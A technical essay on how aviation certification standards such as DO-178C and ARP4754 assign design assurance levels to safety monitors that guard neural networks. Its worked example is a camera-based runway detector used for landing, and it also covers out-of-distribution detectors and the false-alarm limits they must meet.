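# Design assurance of a safety monitor that is itself a learned model

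## Assurance levels, safety monitors and learned components

Development assurance is how civil aviation deals with design mistakes in complex aircraft systems, especially in software. For each function on board, the manufacturer works out the worst effect it could have on the aircraft, and the severity of that effect determines how rigorously engineers must specify, review and test the parts that perform the function. Under the right conditions, engineers may be able to apply less rigour to a part if a safety monitor watches it and blocks, replaces or flags its output when that output looks unsafe. This matters for flying neural networks because most of the usual evidence starts from a written description of the part's behaviour, and engineers do not write one before they build a network.

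### Failure conditions and the five levels

Regulators start from the aircraft and work downwards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised its requirements for large aeroplanes in August 2024 with a final rule, *System Safety Assessments*, and explains how to meet them in an advisory circular, *AC 25.1309-1B*. The basic unit of analysis is the failure condition, an effect on the aircraft or on people that failures or errors cause or help to cause, given the phase of flight, the weather and other outside events. Failure conditions fall into five classes, and the more severe they are, the rarer they must be.

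| Failure condition | Typical effect | Acceptable probability per flight hour | Level | Software objectives (1992 edition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 66 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 65 |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or extra workload | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 57 |
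| Minor | Slight loss of margin, routine extra work | about 10⁻³ or less | D | 28 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no requirement | E | none |

The probabilities in the table come from the FAA. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) is the source for the match with levels A to E and for the number of objectives that the 1992 software standard attached to each level. A development assurance level is an amount of work, not a failure rate, although the table lists the two side by side.

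Rushby reconstructs the figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. Each aircraft is assumed to have ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If none of these hundred conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Modern fleets are larger and fly more, but the figure has not changed.

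There must also be no single failure that can cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure if the applicant cannot show that they are independent.

### Why software gets rigour instead of a failure rate

A pump wears out and a wire breaks, and a manufacturer can count how often. Software does neither. At NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through what follows. A fault in a program is there from the first day and stays until somebody removes it. What varies is the stream of inputs, so failures arrive as if at random. If each input has the same small probability $p$ of triggering a failure, and the program handles $K$ inputs per unit of time, then the probability of at least one failure by time $t$ is

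$$P(t) = 1 - (1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1 - e^{-Ktp}.$$

If the limit is 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight and the program runs ten times a second, it runs 360,000 times during the flight, so $p$ may not exceed about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Demonstrating this failure rate by testing is impractical. The mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester with one copy of the system would wait 1.14 million years, on average, for one failure. With 10,000 copies the wait is still 114 years, and a test that stops at its first failure gives very weak statistics. Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement is also impractical. For one experimental program, the trend implied that 23 more bugs had to be fixed to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would have taken about 340,000 years of running to appear.

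Engineers can test a simple system exhaustively or inspect it directly. When a system performs complex functions or has many connections to others, exhaustive testing may be impossible because nobody can list all its states, or impractical because there are too many. The FAA then lets the applicant use development assurance as evidence instead. This is planned work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors in the requirements, design and implementation. How much of this work the applicant must do depends on how severe a malfunction or loss could be.

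Rushby points out that the classes have tolerable failure rates, yet the objectives for each level all concern correctness, which leaves unexplained why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate. Rushby's answer, which builds on earlier work in software reliability, is to consider the probability that the software is perfect, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. It is enough to believe that level A software is more likely to be perfect than level B software. This is a reasonable repair, though the probability is a matter of judgement and the 1992 standard does not include this argument.

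Perfection in that sense also covers the requirements, where Rushby says most software errors arise. He wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 have complicated that record. Flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor, and the weakness lay more in the requirements than in the code.

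### What each standard governs

The work falls under three documents, one each for systems, software and hardware.

SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), the current revision of ARP4754, covers the whole development cycle of aircraft and their systems, and addresses whether the requirements are the right ones and whether the design meets them. Engineers assign assurance levels during aircraft and system development, first to each function and then, as they break the function down, to each item, meaning an individual piece of hardware or software. The FAA's circular, *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), still recognises revision A.

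DO-178C covers software. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study, reconstructs the argument implicit in the standard and dates its first edition to 1982. Revision B, a complete rewrite ten years later, expanded the set of software levels; level E has no objectives. Revision C updated B in December 2011. The standard specifies what developers must achieve and lets them choose the method. They must be able to trace each requirement to code and to tests, and people independent of the development team must carry out some of the checks. Holloway and Graydon also observe that the whole structure relies on the system requirements given to the software team. If those requirements are wrong, software that implements them correctly will still behave wrongly.

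DO-254 is the corresponding standard for complex electronic hardware, such as a custom chip. A neural network on an aircraft could fall under either standard, depending on whether it runs as software or is built into the hardware.

### Stopping, and carrying on wrongly

A function can fail by stopping, which is loss of function, or by continuing to run but doing the wrong thing, which is erroneous function, or malfunction. The FAA counts both as failures, but they can belong to very different severity classes. On the Airbus A310 of the early 1980s, computers moved the slats, flaps and spoilers, the panels that change a wing's lift and drag. In *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, three Airbus engineers, Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, judge that a runaway of these surfaces would generally be catastrophic, while the computers merely stopping would give the crew a bearable amount of extra work. Rushby also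 remarks that malfunction is often more serious than loss of function.

A monitor protects against erroneous function. In the Airbus flight-control computers that Traverse et al. describe, each unit contains two computers, a command channel and a monitoring channel, which have separate processors, memory and power supplies and run different software. The command channel calculates how far a control surface should move, and the monitoring channel checks that the command channel is operating correctly. When their results diverge significantly, whichever channel detects the difference opens relays that disconnect the unit from the rest of the aircraft. The monitoring channel can also shut the valve that lets the actuator move.

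The monitor turns a wrong output into no output. That was good enough on the A310. From the A320 onwards, all the control surfaces depend on electrical signals, so the aircraft also needs a backup to provide the function when the main part fails. The A340-600 has four such computers for pitch control, any one of which can control the aircraft. If the active one drops out, the next takes over almost instantly. Three would meet the safety objectives, and the fourth lets an airline dispatch the aircraft with one already broken.

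Airbus developed these flight controls to level A and added the protection on top, but its engineers note that an applicant who makes a design tolerant of its own errors may reduce the development effort. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) describe the typical way to do this, which is to place a simple, readily verifiable monitor at level A over a complex function at level C. They add that this pattern assumes losing the function is of less concern than a wrong output, because the monitor's intervention causes that loss.

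### Learned functions and the detectors proposed for them

A learned function is a component whose behaviour comes from training on data. Usually it is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers feed it examples with the right answers, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The developers then freeze the weights and load the network onto the aircraft. An engineer can read every line of the code that runs the network but cannot trace any particular weight back to a requirement. In practice, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), assurance of a network is often reduced to measuring its performance on held-out data, which are examples not used in training. Butler and Finelli's problem applies here too. A million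 independent test images without an error would show, at 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about three in a million. The limit calculated above for a program running ten times a second was nine orders of magnitude lower.

Held-out data usually comes from the same collection as the training data, so a good score on it is evidence about similar inputs and little else. Developers therefore state an operational design domain, the conditions for which they built the function, such as certain kinds of runway in daylight and without snow. An out-of-distribution detector is a monitor that flags inputs unlike the training data. It typically scores how unusual each input is and raises a flag when the score crosses a threshold. Since the score and the threshold generally come from data as well, most such monitors are learned. A monitor makes a missed detection when it accepts a wrong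 output and a false alarm when it rejects a correct one. Either can happen even when the score is accurate, because the score measures how familiar the input is rather than whether the output is correct. In their second joint report on neural networks, EASA (the European Union Aviation Safety Agency) and the company Daedalean put out-of-distribution inputs first in the safety assessment.

### A network that finds the runway

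*LARD* (2023), which describes a public dataset of runway images, gives a reason to land by camera. The present equipment for landing in bad weather is expensive to install and maintain, and it reduces the number of landings an airport can handle. A camera might also help a pilot who is alone in the cockpit. *LARD 2.0* (2026) describes systems that go from runway detection to guidance and have been tried in simulators and in flight. Pascal Traverse, lead author of the Airbus paper, lists Airbus flight trials of automatic take-off and landing in his slides *(Careful) Disruption for Safety* (May 2026).

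A forward-facing camera takes an image, and a neural network marks the corners of the runway and draws a box around it. Conventional software tracks the corners from frame to frame and uses geometry to estimate the aircraft's position. In the version described in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), only the runway detector is learned.

Suppose an airliner is on approach in poor visibility and its autopilot follows that estimate. The network marks a taxiway parallel to the runway, or marks the correct runway with its corners shifted. The downstream systems work correctly but use false corners, so they produce smooth, steady guidance that is wrong. This is erroneous function, and it could be catastrophic close to the ground. If the network instead finds no runway, or a monitor blocks its output, the crew goes around, which means they add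 power, climb away and either try again or divert. A go-around takes time and fuel and adds some workload, but crews train for it.

Both classifications are assumptions. A manufacturer would settle them in a formal hazard assessment, based partly on what else is guiding the aircraft. In the 2023 design, the camera supplements satellite navigation and the radio landing aids, which could catch a wrong position before it did harm. Researchers also do not always count the same event as the failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) counts a runway that the network did not detect as a failure, but in the scenario above a missed runway is the harmless case. Traverse's slides give only tentative levels for artificial intelligence in the cockpit, C for an adviser and B for a virtual co-pilot that would rarely have to act, each with a question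 mark. A network that guides every landing, with no other system to check it, is a harder case than either.

On those assumptions the landing function calls for level A, but in 2023 Fenn and colleagues knew of no agreed way to demonstrate assurance for any machine-learned component. The monitor pattern offers a way to avoid this problem by leaving the network at a lower level and assigning level A to the monitor. That pattern assumes a simple monitor, but Fenn and colleagues warn that simple range checks may not be enough to tell whether a network's output is safe. For example, if the network mistakes a taxiway for a runway, a steady descent towards the taxiway can keep every value within its limits. Some researchers have turned to consistency checks, and *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts one from satellite navigation.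 Others want a monitor that responds to the image itself, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) draws on many earlier out-of-distribution detectors for the same landing task. Many of those detectors are trained models or derive their scores from the network they monitor. If nobody can show that the network deserves level A, it is unclear how anyone could show it for a monitor that is also a network.

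## The level a monitor must have, and what it earns for the function it guards

*Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (RTCA, 1992), known as DO-178B, lets an applicant who monitors a function reduce that function's software level to "the level associated with the loss of its related system function". In return, the applicant must develop the monitor to the level set by the most severe failure condition of the function it guards.

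The credit therefore depends on how severe a wrong output is and how severe losing the output is. For the camera landing system, a wrong position close to the ground is catastrophic, so the monitor needs level A. Having no position means a go-around, and if the hazard assessment classes a go-around as minor, this rule on its own would let the network drop to level D. If having no position were as bad as having a wrong one, the monitor would not lower the level the network needs.

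Before taking the credit, the applicant has to establish three attributes of the monitor:

- Software level. The monitor takes the level that goes with the worst failure condition of the monitored function.
- System fault coverage. The monitor must detect the faults it is meant to detect "under all necessary conditions".
- Independence. The failure that causes the hazard must not also disable the monitor or the mechanism that acts on its result.

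A level describes only how carefully people developed the monitor, so even a flawless range check at level A can miss a steady descent towards a taxiway. Coverage ties the monitor to a particular hazard. Independence extends to the protective mechanism, which in the landing system is whatever disconnects the guidance from the autopilot.

RTCA applied the same logic to other protective software. Software that separates two programs on one computer must have the higher of the two programs' levels, and software that protects a function from changes made by an airline must have the same level as that function.

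DO-178C, the current edition, has the same monitor rule as DO-178B. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a section-by-section comparison for the agency's own engineers, gives the safety monitoring passage a change score of zero, since it only moved from section 2.3.3 to 2.4.3. Holloway and Graydon add that the committee behind revision C was instructed to stay compatible with revision B where possible.

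Run-time assurance, in which an assured monitor switches from a less assured function to an assured backup, follows the same principle. Under the 2021 standard practice from ASTM International, another standards body, the protective components must meet the level that a safety assessment dictates. This allows the guarded function to be an off-the-shelf product, such as an automotive component. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues write in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility* that the design can lower the level of the complex function, but the monitor still needs the highest level required of it.

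### Functional failure sets

Engineers use a more general scheme in ARP4754, the systems guidelines, to share assurance among several functions or pieces of equipment. Steve Beland, an engineer at Boeing, presented the scheme to an FAA conference in *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008), while an SAE committee and its European counterpart were drafting revision A.

The basic unit is the functional failure set, which is one part, or a particular group of parts, whose faulty behaviour leads to a top-level failure condition. The members can be functions or items, and they can belong to different systems. Engineers work out the sets for each failure condition. A part that can cause the condition by itself forms a set of one and needs the full level. Two independent parts that must both behave faultily to cause the condition form a set of two, and the applicant may divide the assurance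 burden between them in one of two ways.

| Failure condition | Only one member | One strong member | Two equal members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | one at A, others at C or above | two at B, others at C or above |
| Hazardous | B | one at B, others at D or above | two at C, others at D or above |
| Major | C | one at C, others by their own effects | two at D, others by their own effects |
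| Minor | D | one at D, others by their own effects | each by its own effects |

In every row, each member must also meet the minimum level set by the worst effect it could cause alone. For example, if an error in one member could by itself cause a major failure condition, that member needs at least level C.

The table follows the draft that Beland presented, and revision A came out in 2010. Fenn and colleagues cite the published version for the usual allocation of level A to a monitor and level C to the function, which agrees with the table's catastrophic row. *ARP4754A → ARP4754B*, a comparison by the training company AFuzion, lists changes to level assignment among the main updates in revision B. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), issued in June as AIR4757, adds information on parts of revision B that are hard to put into practice. It contains recommendations,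 not regulatory requirements. An applicant should take the exact wording from revision B and the notice, and use the table for the logic.

The monitor must have the level of the function only in the column with one strong member, and only when the applicant chooses the monitor as that member. The scheme does not require that choice, so the common summary, "the monitor inherits the level of the function", is too broad. Fenn and colleagues describe a backup arrangement from revision A with the main function at level A and the backup at level C, and they suggest reversing the levels when the main function is learned.

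The minimum of C also raises the lowest level allowed for the landing network. The software rule alone would allow D, because a go-around is minor, but the catastrophic row requires at least C, however harmless losing the network would be.

The option of two members at level B was hard to reconcile with the 1992 software standard, which said that when several components perform a function in parallel, at least one should take the level of the worst failure condition. According to the FAA's comparison, revision C deleted the paragraphs containing that requirement. The monitor rule stayed, and the two documents now give applicants different options. An applicant can keep the function at the level set by its loss if the monitor is at the top level, or put the monitor one level lower if the function is raised to match.

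The certification authorities' software specialists, commenting on the draft, worried that using two level B parts for a level A function looked like multiplication. Beland answered that two level B parts do not easily make a level A function. Engineers still have to develop and integrate the system and aircraft functions at level A, even if each item is at level B. The specialists also feared that applicants would use the table twice, splitting A into two Bs and then each B into two Cs, until four level C parts guarded against a catastrophe. To prevent this, applicants must stay in the table row for the top-level failure condition, however many times they break down the function. Any breakdown of a level A function must still contain one A or two Bs.

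The sets also explain why fault coverage is a condition of the credit. Let $M$ stand for a monitor failure that lets a wrong output through. Divide the network's dangerous errors into those that a working monitor would detect, $N_d$, and those that it would not, $N_u$. The catastrophe $T$ happens when

$$T = (N_d \wedge M) \vee N_u.$$

The first term requires two failures, so it is a set with two members and qualifies for the credit. The second term is the network failing alone, and a network that can cause a catastrophe alone needs level A. An out-of-distribution detector responds to unfamiliar images, so wrong outputs on familiar images belong in $N_u$ unless another check catches them.

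Fenn and colleagues reach a similar result with a collision-avoidance design for drones, in which a checker sends each input either to a group of neural networks or to a lookup table. The table covers the regions where the networks are known to perform badly. Each channel works alone within its own region, so nothing checks the networks on the inputs they handle. The networks' required assurance level is therefore not reduced, even though the design includes a checker and a conventional alternative.

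### Four allocations for the camera landing

In the earlier example of an approach in poor visibility, the autopilot follows a position from a learned runway detector. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* contains a notional hazard analysis for a similar function, in which an erroneous pitch angle is catastrophic, with level A and a limit of 10⁻⁹ per approach. We assume the same for a wrong position, and that a go-around is minor.

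With no monitor, the network is the only member of its set and needs level A. The software that tracks the runway corners and the software that turns them into a position also need level A, because an error in any of the three would reach the autopilot. RTCA's 1992 edition calls this a serial implementation. Beland warns in the notes that even a level A part may attract extra scrutiny when it is the only defence, and that the applicant may have to show the authorities that its development was rigorous enough. Fenn and colleagues think a single learned channel is unlikely to be acceptable for a function with moderate or higher safety requirements.

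If a level A monitor guards a level C network, a catastrophe requires both a wrong output and a missed detection, provided the monitor covers the error and is independent of the network. The level of the rest of the chain depends on where the monitor sits. If it checks the image entering the network, the tracking and the geometry come after the check and stay at level A. If it checks the final position, the whole chain up to that point can drop to C. Keeping ordinary software at level A is expensive but familiar work, and the monitor is the difficult part.

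A very simple monitor may reach level A more easily. Beland's slides treat a non-complex item, such as a relay or a simple logic device, as equivalent to level A when engineers have validated its requirements and fully tested or fully analysed it against the failure conditions. A learned detector is far too complex to qualify, so its developers would still need level A evidence for a trained model. The research reviewed in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) reaches level C for learned components, and even that depends partly on the architecture.

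An applicant might argue that the detector can be below level A because strange images are rare. The draft scheme allows a similar argument for protection against outside threats such as fire or windshear, where the level can fall as the threat becomes less probable. But Beland's slides exclude operations that the crew intends to carry out, and give automatic landing as one of two examples, so the landing itself cannot count as the rare event. It is less clear whether a strange image during a planned landing could count, and relying on that in a design would be risky.

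The catastrophic row also permits both the network and the detector at level B. This can be sensible for conventional equipment, though the saving is modest, because level B had only one objective fewer than level A in the 1992 software standard. For this pair, it is worse than putting the detector at A and the network at C. The detector's burden barely changes, the network must meet eight more objectives than at C, and both are now above the level that researchers have reached for learned components. Engineers also have to integrate the two at level A, and the case depends entirely on the independence of two models that probably learned from similar images.

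The same row allows the network to be a third member at C if two other independent parts, each at B, would also have to fail before the aircraft was in danger.

The last allocation is possible only in a less dangerous operation. Suppose the camera system only drives a display, and the pilot takes over by eye at a height where the runway is already in view. If the hazard assessment finds that wrong guidance would seriously reduce safety margins but would not normally cause the loss of the aircraft, the condition is now hazardous. A network at level C with a detector at level C then satisfies the row, with integration at level B. This is the only one of the four cases where a learned detector looks plausible today.

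There is similar room at the lower end of aviation. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues mention earlier work with a level C monitor over two dissimilar level D components, which corresponds to the major row. They also report an EASA proposal for drones in a middle risk category, which would require level C for functions whose direct failure would lead to loss of control. Under that proposal, a monitor that must meet the operation's highest level would need level C.

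### The conditions attached to the credit

Fenn and colleagues examined the A-and-C allocation with a learned function inside a run-time assurance design. They conclude that current processes would require the learned function to reach at least level C, with credit for the monitor taken only once in the whole design. The monitor would also have to correctly detect all the learned function's failure conditions under all operating conditions, and no failure of the learned function could cause the monitor to fail. They think partitioning and isolation could in principle meet the last requirement. They say it is unclear whether anyone can meet the other two, so they doubt that the learned function can reach even level C.

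A manufacturer can take the credit only once, which is easy to get wrong because different teams allocate levels at different stages. Suppose the manufacturer has already used an independent satellite guidance function, at level A, to justify assigning level C to camera guidance. It cannot then use a monitor inside the camera system to justify lowering the network to level D.

A less obvious version starts with satellite guidance and camera guidance both at B. The team responsible for the camera might then use the hazardous row to build its level B function from a network at C and a monitor at C. The rule about staying in the row forbids this, because the catastrophic condition would rest on one B and two Cs. A monitor at B with a network at C would keep two Bs in the set, and the draft that Beland presented seems to permit it. The wording in Fenn and colleagues is stricter and allows the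 reduction to C only if nobody has taken credit at a higher level, which would keep the network at B. An applicant would want the authority's view on this before fixing the design.

The boundary of the function also matters, because a monitor placed inside it loses its purpose. Developers normally surround a network with ordinary code that cleans up the image, checks ranges and handles missing values. Some of this code resembles monitoring, so they may be inclined to put the monitor in the same package and feed it the processed image. Fenn and colleagues point out that the function and the monitor then need the same level. If that level is C, the monitor is no more trustworthy than the function it guards. If it is A, the network needs the evidence that the monitor was meant to make unnecessary.

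Drawing the boundary tightly around the network also has a drawback, because the code before and after it must then meet the monitor's assurance level. Fenn and colleagues suggest putting the input checks on which the safety argument depends into a separate, highly assured function, and leaving routine steps such as rescaling the image with the network at the lower level.

This is a problem for many out-of-distribution detectors, which calculate their scores from the internal values or outputs of the network they monitor. By the same reasoning, such a detector is partly inside the boundary, and the network layers that feed it need the monitor's level. DO-178C added a review item that applies here. According to the FAA's comparison, when a higher-level component takes data from a lower-level one, reviewers should confirm that the higher-level component can protect itself against erroneous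 inputs. This is straightforward when the input is a number that can be range-checked, but it is less clear what the protection would be when the input is several hundred internal values with no individual meaning.

If the monitor switches to a backup, the backup and the switch normally need the same level as the monitor. Fenn and colleagues point out that the switching rule depends on knowing the conditions in which the network performs badly, and that the network's developers, who work at level C, are usually the ones who identify them. A level A monitor could therefore carefully implement a specification that came out of a level C process. This is likely to be the normal case for a learned detector, because its specification is largely its training data.

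They also question how much the pattern saves. It assumes that assuring the monitor costs much less than assuring the function. With a learned function, the monitor may have to do much of the perception itself to decide whether an output is safe, which would reduce the saving.

### Without credit, and when the false alarm is the hazard

An applicant does not have to claim credit, and Airbus claimed none for its flight controls. Similarly, RTCA's 1992 edition describes dissimilar software versions as usually providing extra protection after the software has met the verification objectives for its level.

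The network must then reach its required level on its own evidence. For automatic landing that is level A, which nobody can currently show. For an advisory function whose worst failure is major, it is level C, which the network can at least arguably reach. The detector is no longer part of the failure set for wrong outputs. If it misses one, the aircraft is no less safe than assessed, because the assessment did not rely on the detector. The detector's own level depends only on the harm it can do by itself, such as raising a false alarm or corrupting the memory of a network on the same computer. With good partitioning and a harmless false alarm, its level could be D.

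Torens, Jünger and colleagues note that EASA's machine-learning guidance includes objectives for monitoring both the operational design domain and out-of-distribution inputs. A developer may therefore need a detector as part of learning assurance, even without using it to lower the assurance level of the function it guards. Many learned detectors may be flown for this purpose.

The applicant has to be consistent about this, though. The detector is back in the safety argument, and needs a level to match, if the crew's procedures tell them to trust the guidance as long as no flag is showing. The same is true if the assessment classes wrong guidance as hazardous instead of catastrophic because a warning would come in time.

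A false alarm is a separate failure condition with its own functional failure set. The detector is the only member of that set, because the network's output was correct. The detector therefore needs the full level assigned to the effect of a needless intervention on the aircraft, whether or not the design claims credit for it. Its final level is the higher of this level and the one it needs for catching wrong outputs.

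High on the approach, a false alarm leads to a go-around, and level D is enough for that failure. A few metres above the runway in fog, suddenly losing guidance could be hazardous or even catastrophic for a single pilot who was not flying by hand, so a detector that can cause that loss needs level B or A. The severity of the loss also undermines the credit the monitor earns for the network. The network still needs at least the level that its own loss requires, and losing it at that moment is nearly as bad as a wrong position.

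Switching the detector off below a certain height would leave the network unguarded in the most dangerous seconds of the flight. The alternative is a level A backup that can finish the landing. Fenn and colleagues point out that in collision avoidance, a manoeuvre to avoid an obstacle that is not there may be a hazard, or may only add to the pilot's workload. In the tests by Torens, Jünger and colleagues, a drone stood in for an air taxi that had to give up its landing if there were people on the landing site. An air taxi might then have to fly to another site, so a false alarm would be serious if the battery had little charge left.

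The limit on how often the monitor may raise false alarms is a separate requirement from its assurance level. Suppose the detector checks ten images a second during a two-minute approach, 1,200 in all, and that one flagged image triggers a go-around. If false alarms on different images were independent, each with probability $p$, the chance of a needless go-around would be about $1200p$. With one approach per flight hour, the limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour for a minor condition gives $p \le 8 \times 10^{-7}$. If the go-around counted as major, the limit on $p$ would be $8 \times 10^{-9}$.

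The usual way to reduce false alarms is to wait for confirmation. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues refer to ARP6539, an SAE document on monitors for flight controls, under which a monitor should resist nuisance trips and allow for the time needed to confirm a fault and react to it. If the landing system acted only on three flagged images in a row, the same calculation would give roughly $1200p^3 \le 10^{-3}$, which permits a false alarm rate of nearly one per cent per image. The real gain is much smaller, because consecutive images are almost identical, so a detector that is wrong about one will probably be wrong about the next. Confirmation also delays the response to a real error, and an airliner on approach covers about 70 metres every second.

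## What is learned in a learned detector

A monitor used to gain assurance credit for the landing network needs evidence, at its own assurance level, for everything that affects its verdict. How hard that evidence is to produce depends on how much of the monitor was learned from data. A monitor might consist of a dozen limits that a pilot can check against an approach chart, or of millions of parameters set by training.

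### Novelty detection before deep learning

Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, wrote that industrial adoption of neural networks suffered because it was hard to demonstrate that a trained network would keep giving reliable outputs in routine use. Inputs that differ significantly from the training data were an important source of errors, so Bishop measured the novelty of an input by its likelihood, meaning how probable it would be under a statistical model of the training data. He studied how the reliability of the output varied with novelty and tried the method on monitoring oil flow in pipelines that carry a mixture of fluids. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, cite it as an early monitor related to their own and object that likelihoods take a lot of computation.

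Other ideas from the same period are still in use. A 1994 US patent, *Method and apparatus for pattern mapping system with self-reliability check*, addresses the problem that a neural network does not flag when it is extrapolating, and describes the simplest remedy as separate upper and lower bounds on each variable. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, modelled normal data as a growing mixture of bell curves and used it to find epileptic seizures in a medical recording. They wanted fewer arbitrarily chosen thresholds, and people still object to them.

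Flight control came about ten years later. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System for the F-15 contained a neural network that kept learning in the air, so that the aircraft could adapt after damage or a sensor failure. Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, proposed a novelty detector to filter what went into and came out of that network. Each frame of data was seven numbers: four sensor readings and three errors in estimates of how the aircraft responds to its controls. The detector finds the smallest sphere that contains the normal frames, after a function $K$ has mapped them into a space where a sphere fits better. It accepts a new frame $z$ if

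$$1 - 2\sum_i \alpha_i K(z, x_i) + \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j K(x_i, x_j) \le R^2, \qquad K(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/s^2}.$$

Here the $x_i$ are training frames, $R$ is the radius and $s$ sets how closely the boundary follows the data. Most of the weights $\alpha_i$ come out as zero, so a few frames on the boundary determine its shape. Liu and colleagues fitted the boundary to 800 frames, or 40 seconds, of normal flight in a simulator. They then simulated a jammed tail surface and the loss of half an aileron, and the novelty score jumped when each failure began. They say the distance from the centre beyond which the detector rejects a frame still needs testing in each domain. In *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, Liu (2005) made the calculation fast enough for real-time use and added an index of how far each of the network's outputs can be trusted.

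An engineer can plot the boundary over seven named quantities and check whether it makes sense for an F-15. A camera image has too many pixel values for that, so something must first reduce it to a manageable set of numbers. Monitors for the landing network differ mainly in what does this reduction.

### Written limits and fitted limits

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* puts three monitors around one runway detector, and two of them involve no neural network. The most basic takes the aircraft's position and attitude, which satellite and inertial sensors could supply, and accepts the image if

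$$l_i \le x_i \le u_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The monitor checks six quantities. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, within 4 degrees of the centreline, with roll and yaw within 10 degrees either way and the nose between level and 8 degrees down. These twelve limits describe a normal landing and did not come from the image collection, so the researchers could use them to correct it. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images satisfied the limits, and the researchers discarded the rest before training. They think rule-based monitors like this one can be verified and certified, and this seems right.

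The next monitor looks at the image but only at its general appearance. It follows a method that Torens and colleagues developed in their air-taxi work. Ordinary code computes four properties $m_j$ of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. The developers fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities with a fixed minimum and maximum, to each property over the training images. If $F_j$ is the cumulative form of that curve, the monitor accepts an image when

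$$F_j^{-1}(\alpha) \le m_j(x) \le F_j^{-1}(1-\alpha) \quad \text{for every } j,$$

with $\alpha$ at, say, 1%.

Eight limits, two per property, came from data here. An engineer can freeze them, look at the images on either side of each one, and review them much like hand-written limits. The justification is weaker than for a descent angle, though. After the clean-up, the training set had 6,410 images of 22 runways, so a 1% tail is about 64 images. Images of one runway resemble each other so closely that the researchers kept each runway's images together when they split the data. The 64 darkest images could easily all show one airport at one time of day, and the lower brightness limit would then reflect conditions at that airport.

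The choice of $\alpha$ also affects the false alarm rate. With eight limits at 1% each, a normal image has up to an 8% chance of falling outside at least one of them, even if the curves fit exactly. If a single flagged image triggers a go-around, the rate must be below one in a million images, as worked out earlier.

### Statistics over a network's features

Brightness and saturation will not distinguish a runway from a taxiway photographed on the same clear afternoon. Detectors meant to assess image content usually reuse the guarded network's features, which are the values computed by one of its layers, most often the last before the output. Here $\phi(x)$ denotes the list of features that the network produces from image $x$.

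*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) starts with a check on a single feature. The check uses the feature's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the training data, and accepts the input if $(\phi_i(x)-\mu)/\sigma$ lies between −3 and 3, which would hold 99.7% of the time for a Gaussian feature. This is the same range check as before, except that the quantity has no name. Checking each feature separately also misses unusual combinations. For example, if two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, they tend to rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) both pass the separate checks, but the second hardly ever occurs.

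The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. It gives (2, 2) a squared distance of 4.2 from the mean and (2, −2) a squared distance of 80. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned it into a detector for image classifiers. For each class $c$ with $N_c$ training images, out of $N$ in all, the developer computes a mean, and then one covariance matrix that all the classes share:

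$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{y_i=c}\phi(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i\,\delta_i^\top,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the gap between the features of training image $i$ and the mean of its own class.

In operation the detector calculates the distance to the nearest class mean and rejects the input if it exceeds a threshold $T$:

$$d^2(x) = \min_c\,(\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c)^\top\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c) > T.$$

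Their full version also combines distances from several layers, weighting them with a small logistic regression trained on validation images, which adds a second learned model. Even without that model, a network with 1,024 features needs a covariance matrix with 524,800 distinct entries. Engineers can verify the code that multiplies by this matrix, but reviewers have no basis for judging an individual entry.

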